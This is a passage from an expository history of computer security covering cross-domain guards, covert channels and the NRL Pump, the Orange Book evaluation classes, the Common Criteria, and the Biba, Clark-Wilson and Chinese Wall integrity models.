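The remarks field can hold far more data. If it allows only capital letters and spaces, its capacity is 500 × log₂ 27, or about 2,400 bits, which is enough for nine keys. A reviewer would stop a string of random letters, but the program could still hide a smaller amount of data in normal-looking text by choosing between synonyms or varying the spacing.

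Hidden messages are a bigger problem in pictures. A program can change the last bit of every color value in a photograph without a reviewer seeing any difference. A one-megapixel color photograph has three million of these values, so it could hide about 375 kilobytes. A guard can disrupt such messages by shrinking the picture or adding noise, though this may also remove details that the recipient needs.

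Office documents can contain deleted text, authors' names, embedded files and macros, which are small programs. A guard can search for these only if its designers know where the file format allows them. Extracting the visible text and building a simple new file from it is safer, but loses the layout and any spreadsheet formulas.

### What a reviewer has to know

Suppose the remarks say "Avoid the north bridge after 0600." If the base knows about an ambush at the bridge only because it intercepted a telephone call, the warning could reveal to the enemy that someone is listening, even though the sentence is short and clear and contains no forbidden term. The departure time could reveal the same secret, even though it would be correctly formatted.

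A list of forbidden words detects this poorly. A search for "nuclear" blocks a harmless remark about a nuclear-free zone but misses "the special weapons". The reviewer will do better only if they know about the intercept, but need-to-know is a reason not to tell them. An agency therefore has to tell its reviewers many secrets or accept that they won't recognize them.

Keeping reviewers attentive is another problem. Suppose a reviewer sees 500 messages in a shift and one message in 10,000 is improper. The reviewer will see an improper message about once every 20 shifts, and someone who approves everything will be right 99.99 percent of the time. The people waiting for a message will complain if the reviewer is slow, but a leak may never be discovered. Making the reviewer confirm each decision, as both of Logicon's guards did, helps prevent keying mistakes but probably does little against boredom.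 An agency could check how carefully its reviewers read by adding improper test messages to the queue, much as the CIA's testers used a trap-door program on the software.

### Later guards and "Raise the Bar"

Later guards relied more on automatic checks of structured data. Ross Anderson's 2007 textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* describes the Command and Control Guard, which the American military used for planning troop movements. Planners worked at a high classification and sent commands to lower levels when the time came. The guard checked the content of each record before releasing or blocking it. Radiant Mercury, a Navy system, also works mainly on formatted messages. It can remove or alter sensitive fields according to rules set for each recipient, then release the message to a lower network or to allies.

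These rules are useful only if messages can't bypass them. Ross Anderson describes building a guard as a pipeline of programs, in which the operating system lets each program communicate only with the ones directly before and after it. An attacker then has to take over at least two stages to get around the guard.

The National Security Agency's current requirements for cross-domain solutions, known as "Raise the Bar", take a similar approach. They require security functions to be redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and impossible to bypass. The Anderson panel had already asked in 1972 for a reference monitor that was always invoked and impossible to bypass. The requirements for redundancy and independent implementation change the emphasis. The panel wanted one mechanism small enough to verify completely, whereas redundancy is useful because any one filter may fail.

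The independence of filters matters as much as their number. If two filters each miss one bad file in 100 and their errors are unrelated, only one bad file in 10,000 will get past both. But if the filters use the same software to read the file format, one flaw in that software can defeat them both. Neither filter will stop the warning about the bridge if both check only format and known terms.

### One-way links

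Data that moves up can damage the higher network, even though it can't reveal secrets to the lower one. In 1984 Fred Cohen showed that a virus introduced at the Unclassified level of a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model could spread rapidly to every other level, according to Cryptosmith. The model didn't prevent this because it allows information to flow upward. A guard on the upward path therefore needs to check for malicious software.

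The simplest way to stop leaks on that path is a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. It can be an optical fiber with a transmitter at the low end and a receiver at the high end. Since the high side has no transmitter, no software error can make it send data back.

But the high side can't acknowledge messages either. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) points out that the sender therefore gets no confirmation that a message has arrived, and may delete its own copy before the receiver has one. A link that loses one message in 1,000 will lose about ten a day if the sender transmits 10,000. Numbering the messages lets the receiver detect a gap, but the receiver can't request the missing message. Sending every message three times helps with random errors, but not if the receiver is switched off for an hour.

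The obvious compromise is to let nothing back except acknowledgements, all of them identical. The high side can still send information by choosing when to acknowledge. Kang and colleagues give an example in which a Trojan horse can make each acknowledgement arrive after either 1 or 2 milliseconds. Let N(t) be the number of different patterns that fill t milliseconds. The last acknowledgement in a pattern took either 1 or 2 milliseconds, so:

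N(t) = N(t−1) + N(t−2)

These are the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about (1 + √5)/2, or 1.618, every millisecond. The channel's capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per millisecond. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes less than 0.4 seconds to send.

Sending acknowledgements at fixed intervals would close the channel, but the intervals would have to be long enough for the receiver's slowest response. Another option is to put a buffer between the two sides and acknowledge each message when it enters the buffer. If the high side stops collecting messages, the buffer fills and the low side has to wait, so the high side again controls the timing. *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems*, a 1997 talk, described this remaining covert channel as large.

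### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a device that makes this signal hard to read. The Pump, which they developed at the Naval Research Laboratory, works as follows:

1. The low side sends a message and, in the basic version, waits for an acknowledgement before it sends another.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer that survives a power failure.
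3. The Pump computes a moving average of how long the high side has recently taken to accept messages. It chooses a random delay whose mean equals that average, and acknowledges the message after the delay.
4. Separately, the Pump passes the message to the high side and keeps its own copy.
5. When the high side acknowledges the message, the Pump deletes the copy and updates the average.

Suppose the average covers the last 20 responses, and each took 10 milliseconds. If a Trojan horse delays the next response to 30 milliseconds, the average rises only to (19 × 10 + 30)/20 = 11 milliseconds, and the random delays blur that small change. To send a clear signal, the Trojan horse has to keep its responses slow for many messages. The Pump can't completely hide lasting changes in speed, because the low side has to slow down when the high side does, or the buffer will fill.

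Kang and colleagues, who designed the Pump, reported that the basic version performed as well as the ordinary buffer, and that a version for several senders and receivers performed as well as any other protocol that served the senders in turn. In the 1997 talk, the Pump was described as "very hard to analyze". Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Quantized Pump, in *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*.

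Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, including Kang and Moskowitz, later found that the result depends on the random delays. Their paper, *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2012), described a way for the high side to send information through the Pump. The scheme can leak information indefinitely at some rate above zero if the random delay has an upper limit, but only a finite number of bits if it has none. Even a finite number could be enough for a key, so the Pump is better described as limiting the channel than as closing it.

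The Pump is also less versatile than a network connection. It returns only simple acknowledgements, so a program can use it to copy a database upward but not to query the high side. An administrator must set up the permitted connections in advance. Otherwise, as Kang, Moore and Moskowitz warned, a Trojan horse on the low side could test which programs existed on the high side.

Two prototypes showed how hard it was to give the sender acknowledgements that were both fast and reliable. One ran on an ordinary PC and relied on the acknowledgements of TCP, the internet protocol that resends lost data. It was fast, but TCP's acknowledgements show only that the receiving computer has the data, so the Pump could delete a message before the receiving application had saved it. The other prototype waited for the application's own acknowledgement. It was reliable but slow, partly because it wrote every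 message to disk before acknowledging it. Its developers had also chosen a highly rated secure operating system, which had little support for networking and which they found painful to work with. They decided to build the final version on custom hardware, with less software to trust. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck write in *The Pump* that work on the Pump at the laboratory went on for more than ten years.

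The Royal Air Force tried a similar arrangement in a £500 million project, which ran from 1989 to 1999, to manage the stores at its 80 bases. According to Ross Anderson, the project began with two databases, one for ordinary supplies such as jet fuel and one for Secret items such as nuclear bombs, and a pump between them. The requirements kept changing and costs rose. When classification rules eased after the Cold War, almost all the information that was still Secret was static, such as the operating manuals for the bombs. To save money, the air force put it on a CD and locked the CD in a safe.

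## The Orange Book and the evaluation of trusted systems

Buyers of a multilevel computer or a guard cannot judge its security by using it, because a computer with a hidden flaw labels files and refuses forbidden requests just as a sound one does until an attacker finds the flaw. Marvin Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that by 1978 developers were claiming to know precisely how to build secure systems, though few had finished one. Some customers hired testers to break into their computers, and many refused to believe the results until they had watched a break-in. Vendors then patched the flaws, but the patches usually introduced new ones.

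The American government decided to have its own experts examine and grade products. The Department of Defense (1985) set out the grades in *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book after the color of its cover. The first edition appeared in August 1983, and the department reissued it with minor changes as a mandatory standard in December 1985. The department intended it to show manufacturers what to build, give buyers a way to judge products, and supply wording for contracts. A grade applied only to the product, so officials still had to approve each installation.

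Stephen Walker, the Defense Department official who led this effort, wanted companies to build secure products for general sale. The National Security Agency (NSA), in its work on codes, traditionally cleared a contractor's staff and told them exactly what to make. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Walker proposed in 1980 to put the evaluators in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. The NSA's director threatened to go to the president to stop the move, then agreed to host a center that would work more openly. The center opened in 1981, evaluated products for free, and published a list of those it had graded.

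### The trusted computing base

Evaluators concentrate on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that the system relies on to enforce its security rules, and can examine other programs less closely. These parts are called "trusted" because security depends on them, whether or not they are reliable. If the base works, a malicious text editor cannot send a Secret file to an uncleared user by an ordinary write. Other programs cannot make up for an error in the code that compares security labels.

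The term "trusted computing base" replaced "security kernel" partly because some programs that had nothing to do with protection could still break it. Schaefer's example is the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. A scheduler has to handle programs at every security level, so a Trojan horse may be able to use it as a covert channel. But the new term was vague, and it no longer implied the Anderson panel's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to examine completely. The Orange Book restored that requirement only in its top two classes.

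### Features and assurance

The criteria distinguish features, which are what a system does, from assurance, which is evidence that the features work and that nobody can get around them. For example, an audit log is a feature, while a team's analysis of the source code is a form of assurance. Two computers with identical features can therefore differ in assurance if someone has checked only one of them.

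Each class includes the requirements of the classes below it, so the table lists only the main additions.

| Class | Added features | Added assurance |
|---|---|---|
| D: Minimal protection | None required | None: the product failed to meet a higher class |
| C1: Discretionary security protection | Passwords; users can limit who opens their files | Tests for obvious ways around the controls |
| C2: Controlled access protection | Permissions for single users; an audit log; no leftover data in reused storage | Tests for obvious flaws in the isolation of resources and the protection of the log |
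| B1: Labeled security protection | Security labels; mandatory access control; markings on printouts | Analysis of design, source code and object code; a statement of the security policy model |
| B2: Structured protection | Labels on all resources; a trusted path for logging in | A formal model; a modular base; a search for covert storage channels; strict control of changes |
| B3: Security domains | Lists of people denied access; alarms for the security administrator | A minimal, simple base; a search for all covert channels; no design flaws found in testing |
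| A1: Verified design | None | A formal specification checked against the model; formal covert channel analysis; secure distribution |

B2 requires a model, which could be Bell and LaPadula's or another that the vendor could justify. A1 adds only evidence to what B3 requires, so a user could not tell an A1 system from a B3 system by its features.

The demand for secure distribution came from a security test of Multics that Karger and Schell ran for the Air Force in the early 1970s. *Thirty Years Later* describes how they planted a harmless trap door, a hidden way past the controls, in the development computer at MIT. Honeywell, the manufacturer, unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon, and nobody found it until about a year after Karger and Schell had published a report that hinted at it. They also warned that a doctored compiler could insert a trap door into every new copy of the operating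 system and of itself. This warning led to the A1 requirement that developers build new versions from source code with a strictly controlled compiler.

### Why the classes form a ladder

A MITRE report proposed letting developers choose their own combination of features and assurance. Its supporters argued that a machine that handled only fixed transactions did not need every protection that a general-purpose computer did. Roger Schell, by then the center's deputy director, objected that procurement officers needed a single scale because they knew how to specify a purchase but not how to compare technical designs. Schell prevailed, and the Orange Book adopted a single scale.

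The letters and numbers imitate bond ratings. The lowest class in each division has the number 1, so nobody could later add a weaker class to that division.

Not all the requirements fit naturally on this scale. Schaefer explains that the list of people denied access was put in B3 by elimination. B1 was supposed to add little besides labels, B2 was already difficult and A1 was for verification. That left C2 and B3, and auditing was considered enough of a burden for C2. The Orange Book also did not specify what should happen if a file's owner gives Adams permission but denies it to a group that includes Adams. As far as Schaefer knows, nobody ever settled this satisfactorily.

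### Proof of the design but not of the code

Early drafts included a class A2, which would have required developers to prove mathematically that the program itself matched its specification. The authors removed it in January 1983 because the technology was not ready. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that specialists on one successful project, a program of just over 4,000 lines, verified two to six lines per working day. At four lines a day and 250 days a year, one specialist would have needed ten years to verify the 10,000-line kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, a computer described below. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

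An A1 proof covers only the design, and developers use less formal methods to show that the code corresponds to it. The computer scientists Robert Boyer and J Moore called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" for one team to write the code while another independently wrote the specification. Peter Neumann, who had worked on secure system designs, replied that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that the quickest benefit came from finding faults in the design. A design proof can find serious errors early, but it would not detect a trap door that a programmer added to the code.

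### Need-to-know and least privilege in the criteria

The Orange Book treats need-to-know as a discretionary control. The introduction to division C describes that division's protection as "discretionary (need-to-know)", and every higher class includes it.

Least privilege appears at B2, which requires the modules of the trusted computing base to be designed "such that the principle of least privilege is enforced". A module that checks passwords, for instance, should not be able to rewrite file labels. B3 applies the same idea to staff. The security administrator's role may include other functions only if they are essential to doing the job effectively.

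Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, notes that the department's 1988 directive on computer security also treats need-to-know as a form of least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder had done in 1975.

But a high grade does little to help discretionary controls resist Trojan horses. The Trojan horse in Captain Adams's editor can still copy the convoy plan into another Secret file, where a colleague with a Secret clearance but no need for the plan may be able to read it. Schaefer points out that even the full A1 requirements have no effect on such leaks within one level. Those requirements make the operating system harder to break into, which this Trojan horse does not need to do.

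### Choosing a class for an installation

A buyer still had to decide which class was good enough. George Jelen, an NSA official, raised this question while the authors were writing the criteria, and Schell proposed a way to answer it. Companion guidance published in 1985 gives one rating to the least-cleared user and another to the most sensitive data, and subtracts:

risk index = highest data rating − lowest user rating

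Under the Defense Department's guidance for applying the Orange Book, a system's risk index was the rating of its most sensitive data minus the rating of its least-cleared user. An uncleared user rated 0 and a user with a Secret clearance rated 3. Secret data rated 3, Top Secret data 5, and Top Secret data in two or more compartments 7. If an agency couldn't be confident that nobody had planted malicious code in its applications, an index of 1 required B1, 2 required B2, 3 required B3 and 4 required A1. The guidance treated anything higher as beyond the state of the art. The requirements were somewhat looser for agencies that had vetted their programmers and controlled changes to the software.

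The Air Force Data Services Center ran Multics for users with Secret and Top Secret clearances. Ignoring compartments, its index was 5 − 3 = 2, which requires B2. The headquarters in the earlier example also has Secret-cleared clerks, but its Top Secret files include two compartments. A single machine for everyone there would have an index of 7 − 3 = 4 and require A1.

The calculation is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how many people are at each end of the range. One clerk with a Secret clearance affects the index as much as a thousand would.

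Many customers asked for a higher rating than they needed. Schaefer recalls contracts that required A1 for closed installations where every user was cleared for nearly everything and B1 would have been enough. At least one contract required A2, a class that did not exist.

### Three systems

#### SCOMP

In 1985, Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) became the first system to earn an A1 rating. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, and the trusted software outside the kernel had about 10,000 lines of C. The verification tools were slow and could not handle the whole specification, so the developers did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 SCOMPs and never broke even. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3. The company dropped the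 formal work and aimed for B3.

#### Multics

Multics received a B2 rating in 1985. More than ten years earlier, the Air Force had approached Honeywell about improving the security of Multics, and Honeywell had declined because it thought the system was secure enough. Karger and Schell tested the system to show that it was not. Honeywell later included the resulting improvements in the standard product instead of selling them as an option. Application developers therefore had to make their programs work with mandatory access control, which many developers for other systems did not know was available.

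The Air Force had also paid for a more ambitious redesign of Multics around a security kernel, which was meant to reach what later became A1. It ordered that work to stop in August 1976.

#### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) started planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. It had a working prototype by 1984 but did not begin full testing at customers' sites until late 1989. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements. The tests went well, and the developers were confident that the system could earn an A1 rating, though they never finished the formal specification.

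DEC canceled its VAX security kernel before putting it on the market. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, said that there were too few buyers and that canceling the product made more business sense than selling it at a loss. The VAX model it ran on was by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way to connect office computers, and potential customers complained. Lipner also observed that DEC had built a time-sharing system when most customers had moved to workstations. Export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would probably have prevented many sales, even to close NATO allies.

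### The economics of evaluation

Formal work made products slow to develop, and evaluation delayed them further, partly because of how the criteria were worded. At C2, for example, the base has to control only "a defined subset" of the programs and files. Evaluators then asked what rules applied when a program outside the subset tried to open a file inside it, and whether the system had to log the attempt. The center treated its answers like legal precedents. Each went through rounds of review that took weeks, months or even years, during which a developer could not be sure which design would pass. The answers also tended to add requirements, which participants called "criteria creep".

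Some vendors gave up because their hardware became obsolete before the evaluation ended. Others received a rating for a version several releases behind the one on sale. The center introduced a faster procedure for updates to products in the lower classes, but during Schaefer's time there it could not agree on how to apply the procedure at B2 or above.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe the result as a vicious circle. Delays made secure products expensive and outdated, so agencies bought ordinary ones, and low sales raised the price of secure products again. Suppose a secure version costs an extra $20 million to develop and evaluate. The company has to recover about $667,000 per copy if it sells 30, but less than $7,000 if it sells 3,000.

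The government's own purchasing made this worse. Agencies asked for strong security in their requests for proposals and then relaxed or waived the requirement. When the Air Force tried to require B2, a procurement officer refused because Multics was the only product with that rating, which made the requirement anticompetitive. The first company to reach a new class could therefore find that agencies were not allowed to require it.

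Demand for the lower classes was better organized. A 1987 national policy, known as "C2 by 92", gave federal agencies five years to provide C2 protection on computers whose users did not all have the same authorization. The policy created a large market for passwords, file permissions and audit logs, but it gave vendors little reason to add labels or mandatory access control, which C2 does not require. Most commercial customers were also satisfied with division C, and banks cared more about improper changes to data than about disclosure.

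A C2 rating could also cover less than it seemed to. In the summer of 1996, the C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and with their floppy disk drives disabled.

Even the center that evaluated trusted systems was reluctant to use them. Schaefer, its chief scientist, could not persuade the director or most of the office chiefs to use any commercial product on the evaluated list. People disliked the interfaces of trusted systems and found the effects of the *-property confusing.

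### Did the criteria fail, or did the market?

Schaefer largely blames the evaluation process. He thinks slow, overly cautious evaluations made costs unpredictable and drove vendors away. He also blames himself and the other authors for ambiguous wording, a careless glossary, and not asking experienced procurement officers to review the text. He still defends the hierarchy of classes.

Lipner puts more weight on demand, and Honeywell's estimate for A1 supports him. SCOMP had already passed its evaluation, so uncertainty about the result cannot explain why so few people bought it. But the estimate still partly reflects the evaluation process, because customers had already seen that A1 products arrived late and were hard to use.

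In 2002, Karger and Schell argued that commercial systems had weaker security than Multics had offered in the early 1970s, and that vendors were trying to add protection to designs that could not support it. Schell helped write the Orange Book criteria and had long argued for security kernels, so he is not neutral. Still, their comparison includes specific differences. For example, Multics marked data as non-executable, which blocks many attacks that trick a computer into running data as a program. Many later systems did not do this until around 2002.

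MacKenzie and Pottinger see a conflict between the government's aims. The government wanted companies to sell secure systems widely, but its export controls kept those systems from many foreign buyers, partly because good security abroad would make American intelligence gathering harder. They do not think the end of the Cold War alone explains the decline, since the vicious circle was visible in the 1980s.

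The criteria are hard to separate from the market because the same government wrote them, ran the evaluations, restricted exports and was the main customer for systems in the upper classes. The technical requirements were demanding but achievable, as SCOMP showed. The larger failure was probably that the government asked companies to pay for high assurance and then did not reliably buy the resulting systems.

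### The Common Criteria

Several European countries and Canada wrote their own versions of the Orange Book, and European critics objected to how it tied features to assurance. A simple device could not earn a high grade just by being simple and well tested, because the higher classes also required more features. A data diode, for example, has no use for passwords or lists of permitted readers. The critics also thought the large number of required features was one reason the proofs were so difficult.

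The United States moved in the same direction. The *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security*, which NIST and NSA issued in draft in December 1992, was intended to replace the Orange Book. It soon gave way to the Common Criteria, an international standard developed in the 1990s that largely follows the European approach. The Defense Department withdrew the Orange Book in 2002.

Under the Common Criteria, a vendor states which security functions its product has, and evaluators check these claims. Assurance has its own scale of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Groups of buyers can also write a "protection profile", a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. This is close to the menu Schell had opposed, and Schaefer thinks Schell was right. He argues that the profiles can produce a huge number of slightly different policies that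 even sophisticated buyers will struggle to compare.

An EAL means little without the list of functions that goes with it. A vendor can earn a respectable level for a product whose stated functions don't address the threat the buyer cares about most, or whose evaluation rests on the assumption that no hostile user will reach the machine.

High-assurance evaluation still exists, but mostly for small products. Chips for bank cards and passports often reach EAL5 or EAL6, especially in Europe, and a few data diodes have reached EAL7. General-purpose operating systems have usually stopped at about EAL4, which a vendor can reach without redesigning an existing product. The American program now checks most commercial products against protection profiles instead of awarding high levels. Since 2014, the main international agreement has required members to accept each other's certificates only up to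 EAL2, or for products that meet certain jointly written profiles.

Proofs about code have become practical for small kernels. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that the C code of seL4, a kernel of about 9,000 lines, matched its specification. A2 would have required roughly this kind of proof, and the researchers completed it outside any government grading scheme.

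## The Clark-Wilson model and the commercial critique

A computer could meet every requirement of the Orange Book's top class and still let a bank clerk add $10,000 to a friend's account. The clerk has to change balances to do the job, so the access controls would allow it, and no secret would leak. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military rules about who may read a file do little to prevent fraud and error, which worry most businesses more than disclosure does.

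The argument led to a workshop in October 1987, which Katzke and Ruthberg documented in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989). Ware's RAND paper, *Computer Security Policy Issues* (1987), also compared the threats to government and commercial computers. In it, Ware explained that his 1970 task force had concentrated on access control because the world of classified paper offered little else and had no concept of automated processes working on a person's behalf.

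### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba of MITRE had already adapted the military rules to protect data integrity. Williams treats Biba's 1977 work as the start of a great expansion in the kinds of policy people could model formally.

Biba gave each program and file an integrity level, which represents how far people can rely on it. The strict version of his model turns the Bell-LaPadula rules upside down:

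- A program may read a file only if the file's integrity level is at least as high as the program's.
- A program may change a file only if the program's integrity level is at least as high as the file's.

Biba's rules stop unreliable data from moving up, whereas Bell and LaPadula's stop secrets from moving down. If a company using Biba's rules rates its payroll program High and a spreadsheet from the internet Low, the program cannot read the spreadsheet, so errors in it cannot reach the payroll. A game rated Low cannot alter the payroll file either.

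Biba also described a low-water-mark version, in which a program may read anything but its level falls to match the least reliable file it has read:

new level of program = min(level of program, level of file)

This mirrors the high-water mark in ADEPT-50 and has a similar drawback. If the payroll program reads the spreadsheet, it drops to Low and can no longer write to the payroll file. A program may therefore be unable to finish its work because it opened files in the wrong order.

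Clark and Wilson thought integrity levels were not enough. A business constantly has to turn data it can't rely on, such as an order from a new customer, into records it does rely on. Under Biba's strict rules, only an exempt program can do this, and the model doesn't specify what that program should check. Levels also cannot distinguish a true entry from a false one. If the clerk and the accounts are both rated High, the clerk may change any balance to any amount.

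### Data items and procedures

Clark and Wilson started from two practices that businesses used long before computers. The first is double-entry bookkeeping, in which a company that spends $500 on stock subtracts $500 from cash and adds $500 to inventory. If someone changes only one of the figures, the books no longer balance. Clark and Wilson used the term "well-formed transaction" for an operation that keeps records consistent in this way. The second practice is separation of duty, which divides a task so that no one can carry out a fraud alone.

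Their model has four basic terms:

- A **constrained data item (CDI)** is data whose integrity the organization must protect, such as an account balance.
- An **unconstrained data item (UDI)** is any other data, such as an amount that a customer types.
- An **integrity verification procedure (IVP)** checks that the constrained data is in a valid state.
- A **transformation procedure (TP)** is a program that changes constrained data from one valid state to another.

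The organization decides what "valid" means. For a bank account, it might require that today's balance equal yesterday's balance plus deposits minus withdrawals.

Records can balance and still be wrong, so Wilson's group at the workshop divided verification into checking that the records are internally consistent and comparing them with the real world. For an inventory system, someone would balance the records and count the items in the storeroom. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that such checks are possible because business records represent physical things such as stock and cash. A security officer has no equivalent way to check whether a document should be classified Secret.

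### The nine rules

Clark and Wilson wrote five certification rules, which people must check, and four enforcement rules, which the computer applies.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Each IVP must correctly establish that the constrained data is valid at the time it runs. |
| C2 | Each TP must leave constrained data valid if it was valid beforehand. The certifier lists the data that each TP may work on. |
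| C3 | The permissions given to users must separate their duties adequately. |
| C4 | Each TP must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. |
| C5 | A TP that takes unconstrained data must either turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, whatever the input. |
| E1 | Only certified TPs may change constrained data, and each may change only the data on its list. |
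| E2 | The system must keep a list of which users may run which TPs on which data, and enforce it. |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a TP. |
| E4 | Only someone with authority to certify a TP may change its lists, and that person may not run it. |

C1 and C2 support an argument by induction, much like the proof of the Basic Security Theorem. If an IVP finds the data valid and every TP preserves validity, then the data remains valid after any number of transactions.

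Rule C5 covers the conversion of untrusted input into trusted data, which Biba left to exempt programs. Designers of AI agents face a similar problem with untrusted text. A program that accepts deposits might reject negative amounts and unknown account numbers. It cannot tell that a clerk has typed another customer's account number by mistake, but it can display that customer's name and address so that someone may notice.

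Rule E4 applies separation of duty to the controls themselves. Without this rule, a dishonest certifier could approve a program that steals money and then run it.

### Users, programs and data

The Orange Book bases access on pairs of subjects and objects. Rule E2 of the Clark-Wilson model uses triples of a user, a program and the data that the program may work on for that user. Suppose a bank teller named Ford has to record deposits. If the bank lets Ford write to the accounts file, Ford could open it in a text editor and type in any balance. Under E2, the system instead keeps a list of permitted triples, which includes (Ford, Record deposit, accounts). Ford can change an account only by running that program, which also adds the money to the record of cash in Ford's drawer. If Ford invents a deposit, the drawer will hold less cash than the record shows at the end of the day.

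No triple includes both the text editor and the accounts file, so a Trojan horse hidden in the editor can't alter the accounts, even while Ford is using it.

This holds only if nobody can bypass the application's controls to reach the file. Participants at the workshop warned of "superzapping", using a system utility to change data directly. They concluded that an application built on the Clark-Wilson model needed a trusted computing base below it, so the model and the Orange Book were more complementary than they had first seemed.

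### A purchase

Suppose a manufacturer buys 200 motors for $10,000. Grant orders them, Hill confirms that they have arrived, and Irwin pays the supplier. The computer's list contains three triples:

- (Grant, Place order, order file)
- (Hill, Confirm delivery, order file and stock records)
- (Irwin, Pay supplier, order file and ledger)

The "pay supplier" transaction works only if the order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice agree. Each separation of duties prevents a different fraud or makes it harder to hide.

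| If one person did both of these | The person could | With separate people |
|---|---|---|
| Order and confirm delivery | Order motors from a sham company and confirm a delivery that never came | Hill sees no motors and confirms nothing, so Irwin cannot pay |
| Confirm delivery and pay | Steal the motors, record no delivery and throw away the invoice | Irwin gets an invoice for motors that Hill never recorded, and asks where they are |
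| Order and pay | Wait until the motors arrive, change the supplier on the order to a sham company and pay it | Irwin has the real supplier's invoice, which does not match the changed order |

Even so, one person can commit some frauds alone. Grant could order motors from a friend at twice the market price, and Hill and Irwin would see real motors and a matching invoice. The workshop's version adds a fourth person, who requests the goods before anyone orders them. That would help if the request included a price limit.

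Collusion defeats the scheme more directly. If Grant orders from a sham company and Hill confirms a false delivery, the documents match and Irwin pays. Every program has worked correctly, and every user has done only what the list permits. A count of the storeroom may show that 200 motors are missing, but only after the payment has been made.

A company can make collusion harder by choosing the people at random. Suppose it has ten clerks who confirm deliveries, and only Hill is willing to help Grant. A false delivery has a 1 in 10 chance of going to Hill, and the chance that three in a row all go to Hill is 1 in 1,000. The workshop also suggested rotating people without warning, splitting tasks among more of them, and lowering the value that any one person controls. Its participants thought having two people type the same data was a weak form of separation. They preferred having people with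 different motives use different methods to reach the same result.

### Could military labels do the job?

Steven Lipner, who later managed DEC's VAX kernel, had tried to meet commercial needs with military labels in 1982. His scheme used compartments for kinds of work instead of secret topics, including one for production programs and one for production data. Clerks and live business data had both of these compartments, while the programs had only the production program compartment. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, clerks could therefore change the data but not the programs. Programmers worked in separate compartments and could change neither. Someone with a special privilege had to relabel a finished program before clerks could use it. Lipner also described a version that added Biba's integrity levels.

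This enforces one important separation, since the person who writes a payment program can't also use it to make payments. It is less useful for the purchase. Grant, Hill and Irwin all have to read and change the order file, and the *-property allows this only if they work at the file's label. Because all three then share a label, it can't be used to distinguish who may order from who may pay.

Later designers went further by adding other mechanisms to labels or replacing them. At the workshop, Theodore Lee, William Shockley and Earl Boebert each presented a way to build the model on a trusted system, and Lee (1988) published a paper called *Using mandatory integrity to enforce 'commercial' security*. The workshop's assurance group considered three approaches:

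- **Lattice systems**, such as GEMSOS, supplemented integrity levels with integrity categories and with programs trusted to cross between levels.
- **Table-based systems**, such as Honeywell's LOCK, assigned types to data and used tables to determine which programs could work on each type.
- **Capability systems**, such as Britain's SMITE, used unforgeable tokens that gave their holder access to an object. A payment program could hold the token for the ledger, while Irwin held only a token for the program.

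The group called enforcement of the E rules "a solved problem". The claim was generous, since some of the systems existed only on paper, but nobody seems to have found an obstacle in principle. Lipner and the lattice designers had shown that military mechanisms could serve commercial purposes, but all three of the workshop's demonstrations went beyond what the Orange Book required, so they did not show that its policy was sufficient.

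#### Certification depends on people

The C rules were much harder to satisfy. Someone has to decide what a valid state is, whether each transformation procedure (TP) preserves it, and whether duties are separate enough. Suppose a company has 300 TPs and its certifiers judge each one correctly 99 percent of the time. The chance that they make no mistakes is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

Programs that are each correct may not be correct in combination. The assurance group asked whether a set of well-formed transactions is itself a well-formed transaction, and many of the experts thought this was the hardest part. During a purchase, for example, the company may for a time have the motors but not have paid for them. An auditor who checks the books then has to set the unfinished purchase aside and see whether it balances at the next check. The model also lacks a rule for repairing data that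 is already invalid, since C2 guarantees a valid result only when the data was valid to begin with.

The group's spokesman doubted that the induction was sound for anything larger than "toy systems". When someone pointed out that the Boeing 747 flew without formal verification, others answered that its builders had taken very similar steps to gain assurance.

Military rules also had clearer authority. Presidential directives and Defense Department regulations defined classification, while Clark and Wilson drew their rules from accounting practice, which the group compared to common law. The group recommended testing the model against accounting standards, stock exchange rules and similar sources.

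These objections are serious, but businesses already relied on human judgment when they approved software and divided up work. Clark and Wilson's model required them to record those judgments so that the computer could enforce the results. Clark and Wilson tried to keep the certification rules to a minimum because they knew certification was harder than enforcement.

### The Chinese Wall

In a small company, Grant may have to place some orders and confirm the delivery of others. This is safe if Grant never does both for the same order, but a fixed list of triples can't express that condition. To enforce it, the computer would have to keep a record of what Grant had already done.

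Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), proposed a model that keeps this kind of record to prevent conflicts of interest. A financial analyst who has seen one client's confidential plans, for example, should not advise a competitor. British rules on such conflicts had the force of law. The University of Texas at Austin's *The Chinese Wall Policy* points out that the model protects confidentiality, not integrity, though its use of access history is relevant to both.

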